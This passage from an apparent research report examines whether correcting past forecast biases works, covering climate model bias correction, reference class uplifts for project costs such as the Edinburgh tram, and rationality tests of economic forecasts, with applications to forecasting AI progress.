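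A warm year in the past is also an imperfect substitute for an ordinary year in the 2080s. Much of the past warmth came from chance weather patterns, but most of the future warming will come from greenhouse gases, and a model may handle one better than the other.

### Letting one model stand in for reality

A *pseudo-reality* or *perfect-model* experiment tests a correction over a century of warming. Researchers treat one climate model's output as if it were the real world. They correct a second model using only the first model's past, then compare the corrected projection with the first model's future, which they already have.

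In *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature*, Maraun (2012) did this with six pairs drawn from four regional models of Europe. All four took their large-scale conditions from the same global model, so the differences between them came from the regional models. Maraun estimated the biases over 1970–1999 and tested the corrections on 2070–2099.

A correction can help even when the bias changes a good deal. Suppose a model was 2 °C too warm in the past, and a forecaster subtracts 2 °C from its projection. If the model is 3 °C too warm in the future, the correction reduces the error to 1 °C. If it is 1.5 °C too warm, the corrected projection is 0.5 °C too cold, which is still closer than the uncorrected one. Subtracting the full past bias makes a projection worse only if the future bias is less than half as large, which here means less than 1 °C,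 or has changed sign.

By this standard, correction helped on average in most of Europe. It worked well for rainfall, except in dry regions, where even 30 years contained too few storms for a good estimate of the bias. It made winter temperature projections worse on average in the Barents Sea, the White Sea and the northern Baltic. In the worst of the six pairs, it also made projections worse in the Alps in winter and in central Europe in summer.

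Maraun links most of these failures to particular physical processes. The models differed in how strongly the reflectivity of snow and ice changed with warming, and in how summer cloud and soil moisture responded. A model with the wrong response has a bias that changes as the climate warms. Maraun distinguishes this from merely apparent changes in bias, which occur when chance weather distorts the estimate of the bias, or when the mix of weather types changes and each type has its own constant bias.

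Recent experiments have produced mixed results for methods that learn from the past. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 machine-learning set-ups that estimate local weather from coarse simulations in the Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa, treating a regional climate model's output as the truth. Set-ups trained only on 1961–1980 systematically underestimated future changes, while those also trained on simulations of 2080–2099 did considerably better. These set-ups add local detail rather than remove a bias, but their results show that relying on past data can itself produce errors in one direction.

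Immorlano, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations*, asked how much weight past observations should have in temperature projections. They trained one machine-learning system to imitate 17 climate models and the observed record, so that it could blend the two. A weight of 0 on the observations reproduces the climate model, and a weight of 1 uses only what the system learned from the observations. They treated each of the 17 models in turn as reality and looked for the weights that best matched its future temperature extremes. The best weight fell from 0.94 in 2025 to 0.84 in 2100 under moderate emissions, and to 0.77 under the highest emissions. Past observations remained useful for the whole century, but became less so as the climate moved further from the one in which they were made.

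Immorlano and colleagues compared this approach with established corrections on one stand-in, a Japanese model called MIROC6. Quantile delta mapping and a method that adjusts the mean, variance and trend reduced the error in projected global temperature by 8–16%. The new approach reduced it by 41–62%, although its weights had been chosen using the same 17 futures, including MIROC6's. Its uncertainty range was still too narrow, containing only 62–72% of years instead of the intended 90%.

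*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) recommends testing a method on several models that respond differently to greenhouse gases, because a method may succeed on a single model by chance, especially if that model warms little. Even that can't reveal a flaw that all the models share. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* uses real observations to compare the biases of climate forecasting models in separate training and test periods. Most models ran warmer relative to reality in the test period than in the training period, and the change in bias was larger for forecasts made further ahead.

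### Why a correction needs a physical reason

Maraun and colleagues show that a good historical fit can mean little. They used quantile mapping to "correct" Southern Ocean temperatures to match winter rainfall in central Europe. The two are unrelated, yet the corrected values looked reasonable even in years that the researchers had not used for fitting. Around Venice, they looked reasonable even though average rainfall had risen by 28% between the fitting and test periods. Because a climate model's days don't correspond to real ones, the test can compare only long-term distributions, which quantile mapping is designed to match. *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading* (Maraun and Widmann, 2018) also rejects this kind of test for climate simulations.

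A correction can reverse the direction of a projected change. Maraun and colleagues describe a global model that puts the Atlantic storm track about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. Correcting its rainfall at each location makes the model match past rainfall, by reducing rain in southern Europe and increasing it further north. In the model's future, the storms move north, but because they start too far south, they bring extra rain to areas that are still south of the real storm track. After correction, the rainfall appears to have moved south. Adjusting the amount of rain at each place cannot fix an error in the position of the storms.

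The cause of some biases helps predict how they will change. *Causes of model dry and warm bias over central U.S.* reports that 14 of 19 global models were too warm in that region in summer and 17 were too dry, and that the drier models tended to be warmer. According to Maraun and colleagues, models with unrealistically dry summer soil also tend to exaggerate summer warming. If dry soil is the cause, the warm bias should grow as the climate warms, and a constant correction would remove too little of it. They suggest making the correction depend on the simulated soil moisture instead.

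Maraun and colleagues still recommend correction, but only after users reject models that misrepresent the processes that matter for their region. Many users need correction because their calculations depend on absolute values, such as the temperature at which snow melts or a crop fails. Immorlano and colleagues found that uncorrected models simulated a typical area of extreme heat in 2001–2010 about three times as large as the observed area, which would make them a poor guide for planning for heatwaves.

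The same reasoning applies to AI forecasts. Suppose forecasters extend benchmark scores in a straight line, while actual scores follow an S-shaped curve. They will underestimate progress while the curve steepens and overestimate it once the curve flattens near 100%. A correction based on the early errors could fit them perfectly and still push later forecasts in the wrong direction. But if forecasters had underestimated progress because they ignored growth in spending on computing power, the correction could keep working as long as spending kept growing and they kept ignoring it. Maraun's rule requires only that at least half the bias remain, but a forecaster who doesn't know the cause of the bias has little basis for judging even that.

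## How are cost estimates for large projects uplifted, and has it worked?

Large construction projects provide far fewer past errors than daily weather forecasts do, but most of the errors are underestimates. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of large transport projects cost more than planned, and that the average overrun is 28% after inflation. One remedy is *reference class forecasting*, which raises a project's estimate by a percentage based on the overruns of similar past projects. Planners call the percentage an *uplift* and the set of past projects a *reference class*.

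The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

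### From past overruns to an uplift

To uplift a cost estimate, the forecaster first chooses a class of completed projects, which should be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one. The forecaster then divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost, after removing inflation, and sorts the overruns from smallest to largest. Finally, the client decides how much risk of overrun to accept, and the forecaster finds the matching uplift in the sorted list. If the client accepts a 20% risk, the uplift is the overrun that only a fifth of past projects exceeded.

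In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used this method to produce uplifts for the UK Department for Transport. Their rail class had 46 projects. Half of them overran by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. An estimate of £300 million for a new railway therefore becomes £420 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and £471 million for an 80% chance. (Flyvbjerg gives £504 million for the second figure, which is an arithmetical slip.)

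Only the 50% uplift is a bias correction in the sense used so far. The 80% uplift adds a safety margin, which suits a client who can't go back for more money. A government that pays for many projects needs to budget for the average overrun instead, which can be much higher than the median because a few projects have very large overruns. In a large set of IT projects, the median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average overrun was 42%. With no uplift, a programme of similar projects with equal budgets would run about 42% over budget.

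Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to get started. That is few for estimating an 80% uplift, which is meant to leave a 20% risk of exceeding the uplifted budget, because with 25 projects the estimate depends on the five or six largest overruns. Even if the projects are independent and the new one comes from the same population, the true risk could easily be between 10% and 40%.

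An uplift is also cruder than the regression equations that weather services use, because it raises every estimate in a class by the same percentage, however careful the estimators were. Kahneman and Tversky's original proposal was closer to regression, since it moved each estimate part of the way towards the average of its class.

### Did overruns stay the same after 2004?

The Department for Transport later commissioned new uplifts from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy of which Flyvbjerg is a director. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) used a much larger collection of projects from around the world. If the distribution of overruns had not changed over time and the classes were comparable, the old and new uplifts should roughly agree.

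| Project type | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | 50% uplift, 2004 | 50% uplift, 2020 | 80% uplift, 2004 | 80% uplift, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The 50% uplifts for roads, bridges and tunnels hardly changed, but the one for rail fell by half. Suppose a railway estimated at £100 million has the median overrun in the 2020 data and ends up costing £119 million. The uncorrected estimate was £19 million too low, but the 2004 uplift would have raised it to £140 million, which is £21 million too high. As with climate projections, correcting for an old bias helps only if at least half of it remains, and for rail only about half did.

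The 80% uplifts rose in all three classes, most for roads. A road budget with the old 32% uplift was supposed to have a 20% risk of overrun, but interpolating between the 2020 figures gives a risk of about a third.

But this is a weak test of stationarity, because the 2020 figures don't separate projects approved before 2004 from later ones. The rail projects date from 1964 to 2011 and the road projects from 1954 to 2019. The median rail overrun may have fallen because Oxford Global Projects added about 300 railways from other countries and decades, not because estimates improved. British roads allow a fairer comparison, since 128 of the 172 road projects in the 2004 class were British. The 202 British roads in the new data give uplifts of 18% and 37%, close to the original 15% and 32%, although the two sets probably share many projects. There were only 18 British rail projects and six British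 bridge and tunnel projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues make the stronger claim that the bias in cost forecasts has been constant over the 86 years their data cover. But almost all of that period came before governments adopted uplifts, so the data provide little evidence of how planners behave once they know that someone will correct their figures.

The 2020 update also gives uplifts for earlier stages of planning. The 50% uplifts are the same at every stage, but the 80% uplift for rail is 60% at the final business case, 77% at the outline stage and 121% at the first, strategic stage. The 80% uplifts for roads and for bridges and tunnels increase by the same amounts, 17 and then 44 percentage points. This suggests that Oxford Global Projects applied one pooled adjustment to all three types and had little separate evidence on how early estimates for each turn out.

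### What the Treasury asks for

The UK Treasury sets the general rules in *The Green Book 2026*, the current edition of its manual for appraising public spending. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias tells appraisers to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration explicitly. They should use data from past or similar projects and allow for the particular features of their own project. The guidance also gives percentages for broad types of project, for use when better data are lacking.

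When the Treasury introduced this approach in 2003, it relied on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's review of 50 completed projects. For unusual civil engineering, a category with only 13 projects, an appraiser starts with an uplift of 66% and lowers it for each risk the project team has under control. An inadequate business case accounts for 35% of the uplift, so a team that fully resolves this problem can reduce the uplift to 43%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that such reductions can reintroduce optimism unless they rest on objective evidence. At the planning stage, the team's precautions are still untested, and the people judging how well they will work may be the same people who produced the low estimate.

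### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the 2004 uplifts was on Line 2, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Arup, which was reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the official rail uplifts. It calculated £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts applied to projects at the point of decision and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. The 2020 uplift for the strategic stage would have given about £564 million for an 80% chance.

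Edinburgh eventually built a single shortened line, which opened in 2014. The Independent's *Edinburgh tram scheme had 'litany of avoidable failures', inquiry finds* (2023) reports that the accepted cost was £776 million, which a public inquiry raised to £835.7 million by including borrowing, compensation and outstanding claims. That total is about twice Arup's higher figure. Critics have cited the tram as a failure of reference class forecasting.

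The two amounts aren't comparable, because Arup's figure was for a different route, used the prices of the time and excluded borrowing costs. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives an initial budget of £545 million for a longer line from the airport to Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's overrun at 52% after inflation. That is more than the 40% uplift meant to give a 50% chance of staying within budget, but slightly less than the 57% uplift for an 80% chance. If they measured the overrun from an estimate without contingency, a budget set at that stage with the 57% uplift would have been just enough.

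Flyvbjerg and colleagues also defend the method by noting that one project in five should exceed an 80% estimate, and that Edinburgh's planners later went back to conventional estimating. Both points are fair, but a single project that stays within its 80% budget is likewise little evidence for the method, since most projects would also stay within a budget with a much smaller uplift. The tram does show how confident conventional planners can be. They put the chance of staying within the available funding at more than 95%, while Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that data available to them implied about 80%.

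### Swiss nuclear waste

Owners of Swiss nuclear power plants pay into state-controlled funds to cover the future cost of burying their waste deep underground. Their 2016 estimate allowed 23% for risk. A Swiss energy foundation that had already called for a 100% surcharge commissioned a study from Oxford Global Projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) examined cost overruns at 194 nuclear power plants and 22 waste stores. Half of these projects overran by more than 67%, and a fifth by more than 202%. Adding these percentages to a base estimate of CHF 8.2 billion gives about CHF 14 billion for a 50% chance that the money will be enough, and CHF 25 billion for an 80% chance. The owners' 23% allowance would have covered the overrun in only 28% of the past projects.

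Budzier and colleagues also looked at underground mines, because the waste store will need deep tunnels. The median cost overrun of 20 deep mines was 0%, so using them as the reference class would have left the 50% estimate at CHF 8.2 billion.

They left the mines out because statistical tests found that mines and nuclear projects had significantly different cost overruns. But such a test compares past projects, and can't establish which group a new project will resemble. It also has little power in small samples. The overruns of the 11 stores for high-level waste didn't differ significantly from those of either nuclear power plants (p = 0.89) or a group of shallower mines (p = 0.34). Nobody will know for decades which class was the better guide, because most of the construction is far in the future.

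### The dispute over causes

The main critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, argued in 2018 that overruns come mostly from scope changes and the complexity of large projects, and that a single uplift oversimplifies both. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that honest errors would fall in both directions, but overruns far outnumber underruns. They also cite interviews in which planners admitted to lowering cost estimates to get projects approved.

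The imbalance shows that the forecasts are biased, but not that optimism or dishonesty caused the bias. If clients usually add features after approval and rarely remove them, costs will rise in most projects even when the planners priced the original design correctly. The cause matters for correction mainly because it affects how long the bias will last. Habitual optimism will probably persist, but a planner who deliberately aims for a low total can lower the first estimate further after learning that an uplift will be added.

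A more practical disagreement is over which budget to measure overruns from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know how well informed that decision was. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the signing of the contract, which usually gives smaller overruns. Either can be right, but an uplift works only on estimates made at the same stage as those in its reference class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample isn't representative, because they could include only projects with usable records. They believe this makes their measured overruns too low, since badly run projects tend to keep or release less data.

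### Does the method make estimates more accurate?

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and found substantial evidence of better accuracy, along with some contrary results and several unresolved problems. Cantarelli also co-wrote the 2018 defence of the method, so the review's criticisms don't come from opponents of the method.

One of the better tests used 420 public buildings in Turkey. Bayram and Al-Jibouri estimated the uplifts from three quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made cost forecasts more accurate. Reference class forecasting did best of the methods before the design was complete, but a simple regression and a type of neural network did better after that. The test doesn't necessarily show whether an uplift will still work years later, because both groups of buildings came from the same collection.

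Other results are less favourable. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and found no clear reason to adopt the method, because existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Lordan-Perret and colleagues studied the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants and found that conventional estimates could do better at moderate confidence levels, though reference classes tended to do better at high ones. Allahaim and colleagues found that a model based on the causes of past overruns in Saudi Arabia beat a plain uplift.

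Some of the favourable evidence is a poor test of whether uplifts are accurate. Oxford Global Projects cite two studies of British offshore wind farms, which conclude that projects are more likely to meet larger budgets and longer schedules. Any increase, however arbitrary, would have that effect. An accurate uplift designed to give a 50% chance of staying within budget should still leave about half of all projects over budget, so a method that eliminates overruns is setting budgets too high.

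Accurate estimates may not lead to better decisions either. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method retrospectively to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Higher cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, the projects' economic performance would not have improved.

Very few studies have followed projects after their sponsors adopted uplifts. Cantarelli and colleagues describe two directly relevant studies. Park compared records of 107 road, rail and building projects and found more accurate estimates in Britain, where planners used reference classes, than in the United States, where they used simulations of individual risks. The two countries also differ in their contractors, laws and funding, so the uplifts may not explain the gap. Themsen followed one very large Danish public project over several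 years and found that using reference classes did not improve its cost estimates.

A more convincing test would be to count how many of all the projects approved with a 50% or 80% uplift exceeded the uplifted budget. The 2020 update for the Department for Transport didn't do this, because it measured overruns from base estimates with all allowances removed. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because an uplift can change the cost it is meant to predict, whereas a weather service's correction to a temperature forecast has no effect on the temperature. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that builders tend to spend reserves simply because they are available, and recommends tight contracts to prevent it.

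### Choosing a reference class for an AI milestone

Choosing a reference class means balancing how closely past projects resemble the new one against how many of them there are. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Servranckx and colleagues of 52 projects, in which forecasts became more accurate as the class matched the new project on more characteristics, but less reliable as fewer projects matched. The choice is harder for new technologies because there may be no past projects of the same kind. No one has built a fusion power plant, so Brown and colleagues recommend a class of other projects that were similarly novel and complex.

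Forecasters of AI face the same difficulty, and their choice of class can change the direction of the correction. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster expects an AI system to reach some milestone in three years, in January 2030. If the forecaster uses IT projects as the class, the date would not change, because the median project finished on time among the 1,318 whose schedules Oxford Global Projects collected. If the milestone seems more like a difficult engineering project, the forecaster might use the nuclear projects from the Swiss study, which had a median delay of 40%. Three years would then become 4.2, moving the date to March 2031.

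A third possible reference class is past forecasts of AI benchmarks, where progress was often faster than forecasters expected. If events in that class typically arrived in two thirds of the forecast time, the corrected date would be January 2029. The implied error is −1.2 years with the nuclear class and +1 year with the benchmark class. Weighting the three classes equally would move the original date by less than a month.

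The best reference class depends on who made the forecast and what it is about. A company that announces a date for its own next model is much like a railway's promoter, since it has to do the work and has reasons to sound confident. An outside forecaster who predicts when any company will reach a certain score has no project to sell, and needs only the fastest of several competitors to succeed. Correcting for past errors might therefore move a company's date later and an outsider's date earlier, even for the same milestone.

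A reference class of only completed cases can also mislead. If Kahneman's colleague had recalled only the teams that finished, he would have missed the 40% that gave up. Likewise, a list of AI milestones already reached leaves out forecasts whose dates have passed without the event happening, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

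## Can economic forecasts that fail tests of bias be improved?

Economists have a better record of past errors than construction planners do. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts every quarter since 1968, and it covers the same economic variables year after year. In the early 1980s, several researchers concluded that survey forecasts of inflation were biased. If they were right, it should have been simple to use their results to publish better forecasts (Croushore 2008, *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*), but this has turned out to be surprisingly hard.

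### Three tests and the corrections they imply

Economists call a forecast *rational* if it makes the best use of the information available at the time. The errors of a rational forecast should average zero, and nothing the forecaster already knew should help predict them. (This assumes that the forecaster wants the smallest expected squared error. Someone who would much rather overestimate inflation than underestimate it has a good reason to aim high.)

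The *Mincer–Zarnowitz regression*, named after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, fits a straight line to past forecasts F and outcomes y:

y = a + bF + random error.

For a rational forecast, the intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. If they differ, the implied correction is to replace the next forecast F with a + bF. This is model output statistics (MOS) with the forecast as the only predictor. A slope below 1 pulls unusually high and low forecasts towards the middle, as it does with temperature forecasts.

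A more general test regresses the forecast errors on something the forecaster knew when making the forecast, such as the latest known error or the level of interest rates. If the coefficient on the latest known error is 0.3, the correction is to add 30% of that error to the next forecast.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko popularised a version of this test that uses forecast revisions. The *Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression* is

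error = a + c × (new forecast − previous forecast) + random error,

where both forecasts are for the same date. A positive c means that forecasters underreact to news: after raising a forecast, they usually find that they should have raised it further. A negative c means that they overreact.

For example, *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that c is 0.62 for forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate made three quarters ahead. Suppose forecasters raise their forecast from 4.0% to 4.5%. Leaving aside the constant a, the rule adds 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.31 percentage points, which gives 4.81%. In effect, the rule assumes that forecasters responded to the news with only about three fifths of the revision they should have made.

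### A correction for inflation forecasts

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, fitted Mincer–Zarnowitz lines to three surveys of expected consumer price inflation. For the Survey of Professional Forecasters over 1981–2002, the result was

corrected forecast = 1.32 + 0.48 × original forecast,

with both forecasts in percent. The slope was significantly below 1. A forecast of 4% becomes 3.2%, a forecast of 2% becomes 2.3%, and a forecast of about 2.5% stays the same.

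The other surveys imply different corrections. The coefficients for the Livingston Survey of economists raise a 4% forecast to 4.6%, and those for the Michigan survey of consumers raise it to 4.3%. One likely reason is that the Livingston record goes back to 1952 and includes the 1970s, when inflation rose faster than economists expected, while the record for the Survey of Professional Forecasters starts just as inflation was falling.

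Ang and colleagues then tested the corrections out of sample, on forecasts made from late 1985 and from late 1995 onwards. The original survey medians were more accurate than the corrected ones, even when the intercept and slope could differ between periods of rising and falling inflation.

### Why the bias was hard to use

The history of inflation forecasts helps explain these failures. In the 1970s, inflation rose much higher than forecasters expected. In the early 1980s, they were slow to lower their forecasts, which were then too high. A correction learned from the 1970s would have raised them further. In the 1990s, forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were again persistently too high, by an average of 0.7 percentage points, while inflation averaged 2.2%. In the published version of the paper, Croushore (2010) concludes that such episodes had nearly ended by the time anyone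 could identify them, and that attempts to correct for them increased the errors.

Croushore's 2026 study tested more cautious corrections on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts made between late 1980 and 2018. Over the whole period from 1971, the average error was about −0.1 percentage points, not significantly different from zero, because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. But his test for changing biases found statistically significant bias in many five- and ten-year windows.

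Croushore reports 24 variants of the correction, including several ways of treating later revisions to the inflation data. Adding all of the estimated bias every quarter made the typical error 6–25% larger, depending on the variant. Eleven variants reduced the error, three of them by more than 5%. The best variant reduced it by 6%. It added half of the bias estimated over ten years, and did so only when the test had detected bias.

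None of these gains was statistically significant. The best had a p-value of 0.15, and even that overstates the evidence, because it was the most successful of 24 attempts on the same forecasts. But 38 years of one-year-ahead forecasts are too few to rule out a real gain of 6%.

When Croushore added the full estimated bias every quarter, estimating it from ten years of errors always gave worse results than estimating it from five. If the bias had been constant, the longer record should have given a better estimate.

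The 2025 study of corporate profits shows that the measured bias also depends on which version of the outcome is used. Statistical agencies revise profit figures for years, so each forecast can be compared with several outcomes. Forecasts of profits as a share of the economy were too low by an average of only 0.05 percentage points compared with early official figures, but by 1.2 points compared with the figures available in early 2025. That is a large error for a share that ranged from about 4% to 12%.

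The increase of more than 30% in the typical error, mentioned earlier, came when Croushore estimated the bias from the latest revised figures but judged the result against early ones. When he used early figures for both, the full correction raised the error by only 3–5%. When the aim was to predict the figures as they stood in early 2025, adding the full bias estimated over ten years reduced the typical error by nearly 7%, a statistically significant improvement. Much of the added error therefore seems to have come from estimating the bias against one version of the data and judging the result against another, although Croushore attributes the failures to changes in the bias.

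Errors that can be predicted from other economic information can be just as hard to correct. Earlier researchers had found that errors in forecasts of American economic growth were correlated with monetary policy that forecasters already knew about. Croushore (2025) found it difficult to use that relationship to improve the forecasts in real time.

### Where correction did help

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested several correction rules on professional forecasts of many variables, made three quarters ahead. They first estimated each rule from ten years of errors, then re-estimated it as new outcomes arrived. The table gives the change in mean squared error for three of the variables, so a negative number is an improvement. The last two columns show how many forecasts each rule improved, out of 12 for economic series,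 such as inflation and unemployment, and eight for interest rates.

| Correction based on | Inflation (GDP deflator) | Real GDP growth | Three-month Treasury rate | Economic series improved | Interest rates improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past error | +42% | +4% | −13% | 1 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz line | +48% | +15% | −9% | 3 of 12 | 6 of 8 |
| Latest known error | −12% | −0.5% | −9% | 4 of 12 | 6 of 8 |
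| Forecast revision | +2% | +12% | −18% | 3 of 12 | 7 of 8 |

For the economic series, most corrections made the forecasts worse. Eva and Winkler think the isolated successes are probably due to chance, since they tested so many combinations. The economist Leland Farmer agrees in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"* (Farmer, 2023) that some are almost certainly spurious, and he recommends formally adjusting for the number of tests.

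The growth forecasts of 2020 show how a correction can fail. Forecasters cut their forecasts sharply when the pandemic began. Because forecasters had underreacted to news in the past, the Coibion–Gorodnichenko rule lowered these forecasts further. The economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts had implied.

Interest rates are the main exception. Adding the average past error reduced the mean squared error for all eight interest rates, by between 6% and 40%. Eva and Winkler attribute this to the long decline in rates, which forecasters kept underestimating. But the eight rates largely fell together, so the results are closer to one success than to eight separate ones. The correction would have made the forecasts worse if rates had started to rise while the average past error was still negative.

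For about two decades from 1990, the average household in the Michigan survey expected too much inflation, and subtracting the past bias steadily improved the forecasts. After 2020, inflation rose much faster than households expected, and the correction lowered forecasts that were already too low. Over the whole test, it reduced the mean squared error by only 3%.

Correcting individual forecasts was more reliable. Forecasters who were above the group average in one survey tended to be too high in the next. Moving their next forecasts towards the group in proportion to the earlier gap reduced the mean squared error for all 23 series that Eva and Winkler examined, by 1–21%. For inflation forecasts by individual households, the reduction was 80–89%. The gains for professional forecasters built up steadily over the years, probably because this correction doesn't depend on which way the economy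 is heading. However, it can't remove an error that the whole group shares.

### How rational learning can produce one-sided errors

The usual tests of rationality assume that forecasters already know how the economy works. Farmer and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, forecasters use every new observation correctly, but they start with beliefs that turn out to be wrong and take a very long time to discover the error.

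The model splits the interest rate into a long-run level μ and a temporary deviation x. Changes in μ are permanent, while x shrinks each quarter to a fraction ρ of its previous size, apart from new shocks. If forecasters knew all of these quantities, their forecast for h quarters ahead would be

μ + ρʰx.

In practice, they see only the interest rate. They have to work out how much of each movement is permanent without knowing ρ or γ, the share of the variance of new shocks that comes from permanent changes.

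Suppose the rate has settled at 5% and then falls to 4%. Forecasters who believe γ is 0.09 treat 0.09 points of the fall as permanent and 0.91 points as temporary. If they also believe ρ is 0.76, they expect about two thirds of the temporary part to disappear within a year, and so forecast a rate of 4.6%. If the fall is permanent, the rate will on average stay at 4%, and the expected error is −0.6 points. When the rate falls again, they make the same kind of error.

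These values of ρ and γ are the averages of the beliefs that Farmer and colleagues assign to their forecasters in 1951. They argue that such beliefs were reasonable at the time. The yield on British government bonds without a repayment date had not risen above 6% since 1727, and most swings in interest rates had been short-lived. Nothing in that history resembled the climb in rates that lasted until the early 1980s, or the long decline that followed.

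Forecasters in the model learn from their errors, but slowly, because movements from one quarter to the next reveal little about the long run. They also can't easily tell whether rates are persistent because temporary deviations fade slowly or because more of the changes are permanent. Farmer and colleagues simulated this 500 times with forecasters who initially believed that rates were much less persistent than they were. After almost 70 years, their estimates were still well below the true values on average.

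The model reproduces much of the actual record. From 1981 to 2019, professional forecasts of the Treasury bill rate a year ahead had an average error of −0.70 percentage points, compared with −0.51 in the model. The model's forecasters also underreact to news, as the real ones did.

According to Farmer and colleagues, forecasters in this position can't use their past errors to improve their forecasts, because they already took those errors into account when they revised their beliefs. At every point, they expect their future errors to average zero. When Farmer and colleagues gave the forecasters much vaguer initial beliefs, the typical error was virtually the same.

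This shows only that rational learning could have caused the errors. Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced the patterns in the real forecasts, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. Forecasters who start out believing that rates are more persistent than they are make errors with the opposite pattern, overreacting to news instead of underreacting. The model also does less well on economic growth. For official US forecasts two years ahead, it produces an average error of −1.65 percentage points, while the actual average error was −0.27.

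### Are the errors a habit instead?

The rival view is that forecasters persistently misuse information. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, for instance, found in 2020 that individual forecasters often overreact to news, even though the average forecast underreacts. They attribute the overreaction to a psychological tendency to give new information too much weight. If a stable habit like this causes the errors, a correction should keep working for as long as the habit lasts.

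The poor results for inflation and growth are evidence against forecasters having a stable habit of error, or at least one that simple rules can capture. However, moving individual forecasts towards the group's produced steady gains, which suggests that such a habit exists, though Eva and Winkler suggest that some forecasters may deliberately stand apart to be noticed.

Interest rates are harder to interpret. In Eva and Winkler's test, an outsider could have made better forecasts by adding the average past error, which is evidence against the claim that nobody could have exploited the errors. Eva and Winkler nevertheless accept that rigid beliefs about the long run could explain the bias. The correction worked because rates kept falling faster than forecasters expected, but at the time there was little reason to trust a rule that was failing for most other economic variables.

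An out-of-sample test can't settle which view is right, because rational learners who start with unlucky beliefs can spend decades making errors that an outsider could correct, and a real habit can be too weak or too variable to correct with a few years of data. According to Farmer's discussion, failing a rationality test may also mean only that forecasters lacked some information.

### Which account would fit underestimates of AI progress?

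Either learning or habit could explain why forecasters kept underestimating AI. If they were still learning, they started with beliefs formed when progress was slower and treated each jump in benchmark scores as mostly a one-off, as interest-rate forecasters treated each fall in rates as mostly temporary. If the cause was habit, they saw the trend but were reluctant to forecast anything that sounded extreme.

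Learning seems the more natural explanation for the early errors, because forecasters had no precedent for such rapid progress. How long learning can explain continued errors depends on what forecasters are unsure about. A few years of data are enough to measure a steady rate of improvement, but it takes much longer to learn whether rapid progress will last, because a temporary burst and a lasting acceleration look the same at first.

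The Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression can't distinguish outdated beliefs from a common habit of caution, since rational learners in Farmer and colleagues' model also underreact. Comparing forecasters with different histories might distinguish them. If outdated beliefs are the cause, people who first studied AI during the recent rapid progress should underestimate progress less than those who remember slower decades, whereas a common habit of caution should produce similar errors in both groups.

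The accounts also lead to different advice. If the bias is a habit, the remedy is to estimate it and add most of it to each new forecast until the habit changes. For forecasters who are still learning, the remedy is to reconsider their beliefs about the long-run trend. Also adding their average past error would count the same evidence twice. An outsider could still correct their forecasts, but would need a reason to think their beliefs about the trend remain too pessimistic.

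Suppose forecasters underestimated a benchmark score by 12 percentage points one year, 8 the next and 5 the year after. The average error is about 8 points. If the bias is constant and the decline is chance, a forecaster should add about 8 points to the next forecast, or less because three errors give only a rough estimate of the bias. But if the errors are shrinking because forecasters are learning, the next one might be about 3 points, and adding 8 would turn an underestimate of 3 into an overestimate of 5.

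## How are probability forecasts recalibrated from a resolved record?

Unlike the error in a single inflation forecast, bias in probability forecasts shows up only across many *resolved questions* (those whose answers are now known). *Recalibration* uses that record to adjust new forecasts, so that events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

### The calibration curve

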